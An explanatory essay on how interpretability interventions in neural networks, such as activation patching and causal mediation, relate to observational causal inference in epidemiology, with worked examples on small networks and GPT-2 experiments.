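# Free interventions in neural networks: how interpretability differs from observational causal inference

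## Why causal effects are hard to observe in the world and easy to compute in a network

Causal inference is the study of what would happen to an outcome if something else changed, such as whether a patient would live longer with a new heart, or whether prices would fall under a different tax. Epidemiologists and economists mostly have to answer such questions from records of what did happen. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a younger field, try to explain which computations inside trained neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, produce which behaviour. Their questions are often causal too, for example whether a language model would still answer "Paris" if one number inside it had been different. But they can stop the program, change the number and let the rest of the computation run. This removes some of the oldest difficulties of causal inference and creates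 a few that epidemiologists and economists seldom meet.

### Two outcomes, one observation

*Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) begins with Zeus, a heart patient who receives a transplant and dies five days later. If he would have lived without the operation, the transplant caused his death. Hera also receives a transplant and survives, but she would have survived anyway, so the transplant had no effect on her survival. Both judgements compare two potential outcomes for the same person, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. The effect of the treatment on that person is the difference Y(1) − Y(0). The potential outcome that did not happen is a counterfactual, which is what the outcome would have been for the same case if one thing had been different.

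Hernán and Robins tell the reader what would have happened to Zeus under the other treatment, which they attribute to divine revelation. A researcher has data more like the table below, which shows six patients from their running example (1 means died, 0 means survived).

| Patient | Critical condition? | Transplant? | Y(1) | Y(0) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hera | no | yes | 0 | ? | ? |
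| Zeus | no | yes | 1 | ? | ? |
| Rheia | no | no | ? | 0 | ? |
| Kronos | no | no | ? | 1 | ? |
| Athena | yes | yes | 1 | ? | ? |
| Artemis | yes | no | ? | 1 | ? |

Half of the potential outcomes are missing, and so is the whole last column. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same case, so nobody can observe the effect of the treatment on that case. A larger study does not solve this, since each new patient adds one observed outcome and one missing outcome.

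Holland allows that one can sometimes compare two treatments by trying them in turn, as when someone flicks a light switch to see whether it controls the lamp. This requires two assumptions. Temporal stability means that the response does not depend on when the treatment comes. Causal transience means that an earlier treatment does not affect a later response. Both are reasonable for a lamp, but they clearly fail for a child who has already spent a year on one arithmetic course and for a patient who has died, like Zeus.

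Researchers usually estimate the average effect over a population instead, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E stands for the average. The first average comes from patients who get the transplant and the second from patients who do not. If a coin flip determines who gets the transplant, the two groups differ only by chance and the comparison is fair. The transplant's effect on Zeus remains unknown, though, and Holland warns that when effects vary greatly from person to person, the average may be irrelevant to the person of interest.

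### Confounding, and three conditions for getting around it

Doctors do not assign heart transplants at random. In the full example of twenty patients, 7 of the 13 who received a transplant died (54%), compared with 3 of the 7 who did not (43%), so the operation looks harmful. But 9 of the 13 transplant recipients were in critical condition beforehand, compared with 3 of the 7 other patients. The death rate was two thirds among critical patients and one quarter among the rest, with or without a transplant. The severity of the illness influenced both who received a heart and who died. This is called confounding, where a common cause of treatment and outcome produces an association between them that is not an effect of the treatment.

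Holland writes the error out. If the treatment has the same effect T on everyone, then

observed difference = T + ( E[Y(0) | treated] − E[Y(0) | untreated] ).

The bracket compares the average outcome the treated would have had without treatment, which is never observed, with the average outcome of the untreated.

For the twenty patients, a researcher can average the death rates across levels of severity, weighting each by the share of patients at that level (12 critical, 8 not). The risk of death is then 50% under either treatment, so the estimated effect is zero. The credibility of this estimate depends on three conditions, which Hernán and Robins describe as often "heroic".

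*Exchangeability* means that, within each level of severity, the treated patients would have done as well on average as the untreated if they had not been treated. Suppose doctors prefer to give hearts to nonsmokers and nobody records this. The patients who receive transplants are then healthier for a reason absent from the data, and the estimate is wrong. No test can rule this out, because exchangeability depends on how the treated patients would have done without treatment, which nobody observed.

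*Positivity* means that every treatment being compared has a non-zero probability in every kind of case. If doctors always operated on critical patients, researchers could not observe how such patients fare without surgery. Researchers can often check this assumption by looking at the data.

*Consistency* means that the outcome someone has after a treatment is their potential outcome under that treatment. It requires a treatment defined precisely enough to have only one potential outcome for each person. Gaining 20 kilograms is not precise enough, because its effect can depend on how the weight is gained. In an example from Hernán and Robins, Zeus dies of a heart attack at 49 if he gains the weight by exercising less, but reaches 50 without a heart attack if he gains it by eating more.

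### Seeing, setting and looking back

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, illustrate them with everyday medicine:

- **Association:** what does a symptom tell a doctor about the disease? In symbols, P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x occurred.
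- **Intervention:** if I take an aspirin, will my headache go? In symbols, P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if someone brings x about.
- **Counterfactual:** my headache went after I took an aspirin; would it have gone without one? This question is about a particular case whose actual outcome is already known.

The "do" in the middle line is Pearl's do-operator, and it marks the difference between finding a variable at some value and putting it there. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain it with a garden sprinkler. The season t influences how long the sprinkler runs, d, and how much it rains, r. Sprinkler and rain together decide whether the pavement is slippery, s. Someone who finds that the sprinkler ran for a long time has learned something about the season, and so about the rain. Someone who turns the sprinkler on has learned nothing about either.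 Summing over seasons and amounts of rain,

P(s | d) = Σ P(t | d) P(r | t) P(s | d, r)

P(s | do(d)) = Σ P(t) P(r | t) P(s | d, r).

Only one factor differs. The intervention cuts the arrow from season to sprinkler and leaves every other mechanism as it was.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level virtually always leave some questions at higher levels unanswered. Without added assumptions, observations cannot determine what an intervention would do, and experiments cannot determine what would have happened in an individual case, however much data researchers collect. But anyone who knows a system's mechanisms can compute any causal quantity by simulating them. Bareinboim and colleagues think such complete knowledge is out of reach for most systems that scientists study, especially those involving people. Researchers who have a neural network's program do have this knowledge,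 because the program specifies every mechanism.

### A language model whose equations are known

Pearl's levels are formally defined using a structural causal model, which is a set of variables and equations. Some variables, called exogenous, get their values from outside the model, and each of the others has an equation that computes it from its causes. An epidemiologist has to conjecture these equations, but in a neural network, engineers wrote their form and training set their parameters.

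Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the step at layer l as

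z(l) = z(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l),

where z is the residual stream at one position. The term a is the output of the layer's attention heads, components that bring in information from the current and earlier positions. The term m is the output of a small network, the multilayer perceptron, that works on each position separately. After the last layer the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The computation from tokens to logits is a forward pass. Every number or vector that it produces on the way is an activation.

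McGrath and colleagues describe a network's forward pass as a structural causal model. The input text is the exogenous variable, the activations and logits are the variables inside the model, and the layers supply the equations. An intervention replaces an activation's equation with a chosen constant during a run, and everything later in the pass follows from the new value. The network adds no further randomness, so the input and the intervention together determine every activation, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) spells out for a small feedforward network.

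Randomness enters after the network has computed the probabilities, when the program samples a token from them. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) therefore treats language models as random, and derives that Pearl's three levels take the same form for questions about changing the prompt, although they mean different things. This complication does not arise when the logits are the outcome.

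We can make the patients' table again for a network small enough to check by hand, with prompts in place of patients. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses such a network, which receives three digits and outputs their sum. Suppose one activation, h₁, holds the sum of the first two digits, another, h₂, holds the third digit, and the output is h₁ + h₂. The treatment is to set h₁ to 9.

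| Prompt | Output with h₁ set to 9 | Output with h₁ left alone | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 | 12 | 6 | +6 |
| 4 5 6 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 2 0 7 | 16 | 9 | +7 |
| 9 1 4 | 13 | 14 | −1 |

Each row took two runs of the program, so the table has no question marks. The last column contains individual effects, which no hospital study can provide. These effects differ from prompt to prompt, even in sign, which an average would have hidden. The procedure is the same for a large language model, where the outcome is a logit and the intervention might set an attention head's output. Researchers call the procedure activation patching when the inserted value comes from a run on another input.

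Brady Neal argues in *The Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference* that the problem can be avoided for programs in general, because we can edit the line that assigns the treatment and run the program again to see the other outcome. One of Neal's examples is the learning rate, which controls how large a step a network takes at each update in training. To find the effect of changing it on a particular network's test error, we can train the network twice with everything else fixed and subtract one test error from the other. In another example, a software agent has three possible actions. We can observe all three potential outcomes by running the program once for each action, from the same state and with the same random seed. Neal grants that the problem remains outside the computer, except to the extent that people can build good enough simulations of the world.

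Limited computing power can make causal effects hard to observe even in a neural network. *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (2022) takes training settings as the treatment, as Neal does, and points out that retraining a large network under every setting is infeasible. Most potential outcomes therefore remain unobserved, which is the fundamental problem of causal inference. Interventions on activations avoid this problem more easily because they need a second forward pass but no second training run.

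The assumptions that Holland could only call plausible hold by construction in a network. A network with fixed weights responds to a given prompt the same way whenever it is run, and once the experimenter resets it, one run does not affect the next. Exchangeability is not a concern when each prompt serves as its own comparison. "Set h₁ to 9" is also a much more definite intervention than "gain 20 kilograms". Positivity is not satisfied, but it is not needed by an experimenter who can insert a value that no input would ever produce. Geiger and colleagues call networks "completely closed and controlled systems" and conclude that the usual obstacles of unobserved variables do not arise. They see the difficulty as finding a simple description of what millions of fully observable numbers are doing.

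In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that activation patching does not reach the third level of Pearl's hierarchy, counterfactuals. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and an experimenter replaces the activation at layer 5 with the one from a prompt about the Colosseum. They argue that a true counterfactual requires first using the original run to infer the hidden factors that produced it, then holding those factors fixed while making the change. Patching only replaces the activation, so they class it as an intervention.

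A single forward pass from prompt to logits seems to leave nothing to infer, because the prompt is the only exogenous variable, and the experimenter knows it and reuses it in the second run. The objection is stronger against claims about concepts. If someone concludes that the model would have answered differently had it "represented another location", the represented location is not one of the network's own variables, and nobody knows its equation.

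### An activation that nothing reads

Now add a third activation to the adding network. Let h₃ hold the sum of all three digits, and give it a weight of zero in the last step:

output = 1 · h₁ + 1 · h₂ + 0 · h₃.

Geiger and colleagues construct a similar case in an appendix, with activations that encode digits perfectly and contribute nothing to the answer.

Suppose a researcher can only observe this network, as an epidemiologist observes patients. Over the thousand possible prompts, h₃ has a correlation of exactly 1 with the output, compared with about 0.82 for h₁ and about 0.58 for h₂. Anyone looking for the cause of the output in these records would pick h₃. Now suppose the researcher can intervene, and sets h₃ to 0, 9 and then 1,000. The output for the prompt "1 2 3" is 6 every time, and the outputs for the other 999 prompts do not change either. Raising h₁ by one, however, raises the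 output by one.

Better statistics would not have prevented the mistake. The digits are a common cause of h₃ and the output, so this is ordinary confounding, and the textbook remedy is to compare cases with the same digits but different values of h₃. No such cases exist, because h₃ has only one possible value once the prompt is fixed. Positivity therefore fails for every prompt, as it does for any activation in any deterministic network. Regression cannot distinguish the two explanations either, since "output = h₁ + h₂" and "output = h₃" both fit the records without error.

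In a network this small, one could also find the answer by looking at the zero weight, but inspection seldom works at scale. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) observes that intervening on a neuron reveals a causal link to all the neurons downstream of it, which merely reproduces the wiring diagram. Researchers want to know how much a given activation matters to a given behaviour, and they have to run the network to find out.

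Trained networks contain activations similar to h₃. Researchers usually observe them with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, later layers may never use a property that a probe decodes with high accuracy.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports an experiment on a model's true-or-false answers. The experiment split the activations into many separate features and ranked them in two ways, by how heavily a probe relied on them and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Ablating a feature meant replacing its value so that it no longer carried information about the input. Ablating the features that only the probe relied on disturbed the probe's readout but left the model's behaviour unchanged. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped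 the model's answers far more often.

The accuracy of a probe can be a poor guide to whether the activations it reads affect the prediction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines transformers that count the objects in an image. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the activations at the objects' positions, but patching those activations didn't affect the prediction. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the same positions, but patching there changed the prediction.

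## Rerunning the model: activation patching as an exact counterfactual

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a network into another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in".

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Start a second run, on "The Colosseum is in".
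3. When this run reaches the chosen component, for example the multilayer perceptron in one layer, overwrite the component's output with the saved one. Let the later layers compute from the new value.
4. Read the logits for "Rome" and "Paris", and compare them with the logits from an ordinary run on "The Colosseum is in".

The experimenter usually repeats this for every layer or every attention head. If a patch moves the output from "Rome" towards "Paris", the activation carried information about the landmark that later layers use. Components that only encode that the text is English or about a place have the same activations on both prompts, so patching them changes nothing. To find where the model represents the language, an experimenter would use an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence for the first run.

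### The arithmetic of a patch

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a network small enough to follow by hand. It receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to decide whether both are 1:

h₁ = 0.94 x₁ − 0.34 x₂

h₂ = 0.34 x₁ + 0.94 x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

The network answers "true" when its output is above zero. On the input (0, 1), h₁ is −0.34, h₂ is 0.94 and the output is −1.2, so the network correctly answers "false". If we set h₁ to 1.34 and leave h₂ unchanged, the output becomes 1.34 + 0.94 − 1.8 = 0.48, and the answer changes to "true". The effect of this intervention on this input is the change in output, 1.68.

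The value 1.34 does not come from a run, though. None of the four possible inputs produces it, so this is an intervention but not a patch. The weights also give the result of every real patch on h₁:

| Value given to h₁ | Input that produces it | Output on (0, 1) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.34 | (0, 1), no change | −1.20 | false |
| 0 | (0, 0) | −0.86 | false |
| 0.60 | (1, 1) | −0.26 | false |
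| 0.94 | (1, 0) | 0.08 | true |
| 1.34 | none | 0.48 | true |

The network answers "true" on (1, 1), but inserting h₁ from that run leaves the answer at "false" because x₁ also affects h₂, and the patch does not change h₂ from its value for x₁ = 0. The missing 0.34 keeps the output below zero. Geiger and colleagues conclude that h₁ does not simply stand for the first input, and they find a better match by patching along a rotated direction that combines both units. Every number in the table is exact, but someone who assumed that h₁ stored x₁ would have predicted the wrong answer for the patch from (1, 1).

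### Measuring how much a patch restores

A common test case for patching is indirect object identification. In a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". Researchers usually measure performance by the logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to the probability of "Mary" for two reasons. The effect of a component that raises both names' logits equally cancels out, so the difference reflects the choice between them. Probabilities also respond unevenly, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But if the model initially favours the wrong name, a patch that merely damages the model can lower that name's logit and look like an improvement, so they suggest checking the two logits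 separately as well.

The experimenter needs a second prompt on which the behaviour fails or changes, such as the same sentence with Mary giving the drink. Researchers call the original prompt clean and the altered one corrupted. If the experimenter patches clean activations into the corrupted run, the share of the clean behaviour that comes back is the normalised recovery:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

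Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted prompt and 2.5 in the patched run. Recovery is then (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75. A recovery of 0 means the patch left the logit difference at its corrupted value, and 1 means it restored the clean value.

The ratio can fall outside this range. A patched logit difference of 5 would give 1.17, and one of −3 would give −0.17. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* cuts such values off at 1 and 0, which keeps a few extreme prompts from dominating an average. But a component that pushes towards the wrong name then gets the same score as one that does nothing. The cutoff also changes averages. Two prompts with recoveries of 1.3 and 0.7 average 1.0 without the cutoff and 0.85 with it.

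Recovery also depends on how the corrupted prompt differs from the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to alter the Mary and John sentence. Swapping the roles of the two names changes the correct name and its position. Also swapping their positions changes the correct name but keeps it in the same position. Replacing the second "John" with a third name removes the repetition that the model uses to rule out "John". A head that tracks only position would matter in the first comparison and score zero in the second.

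### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

So far the patches have gone from the clean run into the corrupted one, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. Denoising shows which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. The reverse, noising, puts corrupted activations into the clean run and shows which ones are necessary to maintain the behaviour. The two methods can give completely different results.

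Suppose a component C computes its output from two earlier components, A and B. A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted prompt. The table shows how patching only A affects C.

| C computes | Clean run | Corrupted run | Denoising A | Noising A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 (no effect) | 0 (behaviour lost) |
| A OR B | 1 | 0 | 1 (behaviour restored) | 1 (no effect) |

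If C requires both inputs, restoring A doesn't recover the behaviour while B remains corrupted, but corrupting A is enough to break it. If C requires only one, restoring A is enough to recover the behaviour, but corrupting A alone doesn't break it. Denoising alone would therefore miss A in the first circuit, and noising alone would miss it in the second. Both structures occur in transformers, where one head may depend on an earlier head and several heads may perform the same function.

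A component can also be sufficient in this sense and still depend on earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". When the corrupted prompt consists of random words, denoising the neuron alone restores the answer. But the neuron's saved value already reflects what the head did in the clean run, so the result does not show that the model could produce the answer without the head. Noising detects the head, the neuron and both words.

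An experimenter can restrict a patch to one connection to find out what one component passes to another. In path patching, a single later component receives the new value and everything else receives the original. In the Nobel example, restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to bring back "Prize".

### The aspirin a patient would have taken

Patching measures a quantity that statisticians defined for studies of people but have hardly ever been able to observe. Mediation analysis estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, Pearl (2013) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may itself affect their recovery.

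Let Y(x, m) be a patient's outcome if the experimenter sets the treatment to x and the mediator to m. Let M(x) be the amount of aspirin that the same patient would take under treatment x. Then Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome for a patient who receives the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. Pearl defines two effects:

natural direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

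natural indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)).

To measure the direct effect, the experimenter gives the patient the drug but keeps their aspirin at the amount they would have taken without it. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter withholds the drug and gives the patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken with it. A manufacturer hoping to eliminate the headaches would want to know the direct effect, to see whether the drug would still work. A trial that gave everyone the same dose of aspirin would not answer this, because patients also take aspirin for other reasons and in different amounts.

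Nobody can observe Y(1, M(0)) in such a patient. The experimenter can learn M(0) only by leaving the patient untreated, and then cannot also treat the patient in the same period. Statisticians call quantities like this cross-world because they combine what happens under two incompatible treatments.

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, show that even a trial that treats each patient in one period and not in another cannot separate the two effects without special assumptions if the experimenter randomises only the treatment. If the first period had no lasting effect, the trial would reveal M(0), M(1) and the outcome with and without treatment, but not Y(0, M(1)). That requires a further period without the drug in which the experimenter imposes M(1), the dose recorded during treatment. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights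 into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, observe that trials can rarely return people to their original state.

Randomising the aspirin as well does not reveal how many patients would recover under Y(1, M(0)). Suppose half of all patients would take aspirin if left untreated and that, once treated, half recover only with aspirin and the other half only without it. If the patients who would take aspirin are the ones who need it, everyone recovers under Y(1, M(0)). If they are the ones who recover only without it, nobody does. In both populations, a trial that assigns drug and aspirin at random would find a 50% recovery rate among treated patients given aspirin and the same rate among those not given it. Half of an untreated group would take aspirin in both cases too. Even a larger trial of the same kind could not distinguish 100% recovery from 0% under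 Y(1, M(0)).

Researchers usually deal with this by assuming that M(0) and Y(1, m) are unrelated, perhaps after adjusting for known differences between patients. Andrews and Didelez explain how this assumption could fail in a study of knee replacement, where the mediator is walking speed and the outcome is quality of life. They imagine a gene that slows people down by damaging their natural knees and also makes surgical scars heal badly. The gene affects walking speed only in patients who have no operation, and scarring only in patients who have one. It therefore links M(0) to Y(1, m) without acting as an ordinary confounder of walking speed and quality of life in either group, so data from the two groups would not reveal the link.

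Statisticians who reject the assumption can settle for a range of possible values, which in the aspirin example runs from 0 to 100%. They can also ask a different question. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2026) describes two common substitutes. The first gives each patient a dose drawn at random from the doses that people take under the other treatment, which few doctors would do. The second hypothetically splits the treatment into one part that acts only through the mediator and another that acts only in other ways. Such a split is plausible for a vaccine whose ingredients cause immunity and side effects separately, but less so for many other treatments.

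Nabi and Benkeser propose looking for a trait, present before treatment, that determines what the mediator would have been. In a vaccine trial, this trait would identify everyone who would catch the disease if unvaccinated. They do not claim that such traits exist in most studies. In a neural network, a saved activation gives exactly the value the mediator would have had.

### From patients to prompts

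For a network, let the treatment be the prompt, the mediator an activation and the outcome a logit difference. The experimenter first runs the network on prompt x and saves the activation, M(x), then resets the program and runs it on another prompt, x′, with the saved value inserted. The result is Y(x′, M(x)) for the same network and the same pair of prompts. This patched run is the further period that the drug trial lacked. Because the experimenter observes Y(x′, M(x)) directly, she needs no assumption about unrelated potential outcomes.

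Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues introduced this approach to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). They used it to study gender bias in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Given "The nurse said that", the model assigns "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they keep "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man". To measure the direct effect, they put "man" in the prompt and hold the neuron at its value for "nurse".

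In another test, Vig and colleagues used prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and changed "she" to "he" as the intervention. They then patched the attention weights of each head. In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, patching 10 well-chosen heads had as large an effect as patching all 144. The first six of these were in layers 4 and 5. A network with random weights did not show this concentration, so training produced it.

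Vig and colleagues also found that the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, which they called surprising because a transformer is not linear. Pearl had shown that such a sum is guaranteed only in linear systems. He describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient. If aspirin alone does nothing, the drug has no natural indirect effect either, yet it cures the patient because the drug and aspirin work together, like the inputs to the AND circuit above.

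Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, use this point to explain why the two directions of patching disagree. Write c for the clean prompt and k for the corrupted one. Then

denoising effect = Y(k, M(c)) − Y(k)

noising effect = Y(c) − Y(c, M(k)).

The first is Pearl's natural indirect effect. Confusingly, other authors give the same name to the second, among them *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018). Subtracting one from the other leaves an interaction term,

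Y(c) − Y(k, M(c)) − Y(c, M(k)) + Y(k),

which measures how far the component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. For component A it is +1 in the AND circuit and −1 in the OR circuit. In a transformer, information can always travel around a component through the residual stream, so any component can have such an interaction.

A head's denoising and noising effects can differ greatly. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured both for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of Mary-and-John prompts, where the corrupted sentence in each pair had three different names. One head in layer 9 helps copy the correct name to the output. Restoring its clean value in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest denoising effect of any head. Removing that value from an otherwise clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest noising effect.

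Nine other heads, which help the model detect that a name has appeared twice, showed the opposite pattern. All nine were among the top 26 heads when ranked by noising, but most had denoising effects close to zero. Restoring one of these heads in a corrupted run has little effect if the later heads that use its output are still processing a sentence without a repeated name. A researcher who only denoised would probably leave such heads out of the circuit, and one who only noised might underrate the copying head.

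On these prompts, the correlation between the two rankings across all heads was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. It was 0.996 on prompts that differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is small when the change of prompt barely changes the component or barely changes the rest of the network. They suggest that this is why Vig and colleagues, who changed a single pronoun, found nearly additive effects.

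Interactions also make it risky to predict the effect of patching a group from the effects of its members. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 heads for this task. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues noised these 26 heads together, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but when they noised all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit help the model choose the right name while the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong one when the circuit is broken. All these causal effects were measured correctly, and they differ because each is the effect of a component or group against a particular background.

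### One prompt is exact, an average is an estimate

The effect of a patch on one pair of prompts is exact, apart from rounding in the computer's arithmetic, but it is limited to that pair. Joshi and colleagues consider a model that someone has tricked into complying with a harmful request. If changing an activation makes the model refuse, an experimenter can conclude that the change would have caused refusal in that forward pass, but not that it would work on the next such request.

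Most papers therefore report an average over many prompts. This average has sampling error, since a different set of prompts would give a somewhat different value.

Amir Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* treats such averages the way a statistician would treat the result of a survey. The researcher first states which inputs and which interventions the claim is about. Each test draws one of each at random and produces a score between 0 and 1. To estimate the true average to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, it is enough to run

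n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

tests. For a margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence this comes to 738 tests, and for a margin of 0.01 to 18,445.

The formula assumes the researcher chooses n beforehand. In practice, people look at the results as they come in and stop when the results seem clear, which makes a chance run of favorable results more likely to be published. Asiaee's remedy is an interval that remains valid however often someone looks. The simplest version gives a margin of 0.046 after 5,000 tests, compared with 0.019 for a sample size chosen in advance. A second version gives a narrower interval when the scores vary little from test to test.

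Asiaee tried both methods on circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, by patching their clean activations into corrupted runs. The average recoveries lay between 0.959 and 0.972. After 2,000 tests, the simple method's margin was about 0.070, too wide to rank the circuits. The second method reduced it to about 0.005, which is narrow enough to rank the 13-head circuit (0.972) above the 7-head circuit (0.959), but not to separate the 3-head circuit (0.964) from the 7-head one. The second method needed 102 tests to show that the 13-head circuit recovers at least 0.90 on average, while the simple method needed 1,875.

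If a researcher searches for important components by testing all 144 heads and reports the one with the highest average, that average is probably too high, because a head is more likely to be selected when chance raises its average. A simple correction is to divide the permitted error probability by the number of heads. Concentrating tests on interventions that seem to cause failures also distorts the average, unless the researcher gives those tests less weight.

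Running more tests cannot make up for a vague choice of interventions. In another experiment, Asiaee trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and compressed one of its layers from 512 units to 256, using learned formulas to make up for the missing units. Asiaee then tested whether the small network still responded like the large one when its internal state was changed. Each test used two images, and for each of the 256 units, a random draw decided whether to replace its value on the first image with its value on the second. Asiaee made the corresponding replacement in the large network and checked whether the two networks named the same digit.

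The networks agreed in an estimated 98.4% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 55.9% when the chance was 50%. The margin of error on the lower figure was 4.6 percentage points, so sampling error cannot explain the gap. The compressed network was the same in both cases, and only the interventions changed. Researchers who report how faithful a compressed network is therefore have to state how much of its internal state the tests replaced.

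## Setting activations to values the model never produces

Asiaee swapped half of a layer's units between two images, so the layer held a mixture of values that probably no single image would produce. The network still output a digit, whereas hospital records contain no outcomes for treatments doctors never gave. Interpretability researchers can therefore measure effects no observational study could estimate, but some of these effects occur only in states the model never enters in normal use.

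### Gaps in the data

Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, give an illustrative sample of 246 people in four groups. In one group, all 15 people took the treatment and 7 had the outcome. Estimating the treatment's effect in this group also requires the risk of the outcome among its untreated members. The group has no untreated members, so calculating their risk would mean dividing zero by zero.

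If people in this group go untreated 1% of the time, a sample of 15 has an 86% chance of containing no untreated person, but a large enough sample would probably include some. If they never go untreated, just as doctors do not knowingly give penicillin to patients who are allergic to it, positivity fails in the population itself and more data will not help.

Researchers can leave the group out and estimate the effect for everyone else. They can also report a range for the average untreated risk in the whole sample, which is about 6 percentage points wide because the group's untreated risk could be anything from 0 to 100%. Or they can fit a statistical model to the other groups and use it to predict the missing risk, assuming that the pattern in those groups also holds in this one.

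The existing data cannot confirm that assumption. In an example from *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability*, patients start with a value of 0 or 1 and nobody receives treatment. Untreated patients keep their starting value, and treatment would add 1 to it. This rule fits the records, but so does one under which treatment sets everyone's value to 0. For a treated patient who started at 1, the first rule predicts 2 and the second predicts 0. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) makes a similar point about trials that admit only HIV patients below a certain count of immune cells. Even if researchers knew exactly how the effect varied with the count below the cutoff, they would have no information about patients above it.

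In a network, the experimenter can find out what happens when an activation takes a given value by setting it and running the network, even if no input produces that value. For example, h₁ can be set to 1.34 in the small network that checks whether two inputs are both 1, although no input gives h₁ that value.

Interpretability researchers can collect as much data as they like on states the model never produces, but they usually want to explain what it does normally. Epidemiologists have the opposite problem, since they have data on ordinary cases and would have to extrapolate to cases that never occur. Both have to assume that the same mechanism operates inside and outside the normal range.

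### The natural distribution

Once the prompt is fixed, positivity fails for every activation, so researchers need a looser standard to separate ordinary interventions from extraordinary ones. *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process* gives a general form of positivity, which requires any treatment the intervention could assign to be possible in the observational study for people with the same history. If we drop the requirement about history, an intervention on a network meets the standard when the model would enter the new state on some input, even if not on this one.

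The natural distribution is the distribution of activations at a given place in the network over a stated set of inputs, such as the prompts in a benchmark. An intervention is off-distribution if it creates a state outside the region these activations occupy. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such states divergent in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. They apply the test to each class separately, so a state the experimenter intends as an example of class A is divergent if it lies outside the region for class A, even if it would be normal for class B.

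Activations can form a combination the model never produces, even when the model produces each value separately. The network that checks for two 1s produces only four pairs (h₁, h₂): (0, 0), (−0.34, 0.94), (0.94, 0.34) and (0.60, 1.28). The patches on the input (0, 1) replaced h₁ and kept h₂ at 0.94, giving (0, 0.94), (0.60, 0.94) and (0.94, 0.94). Each value came from a real run, but no input produces any of these three pairs, including (0.94, 0.94), which made the network answer "true".

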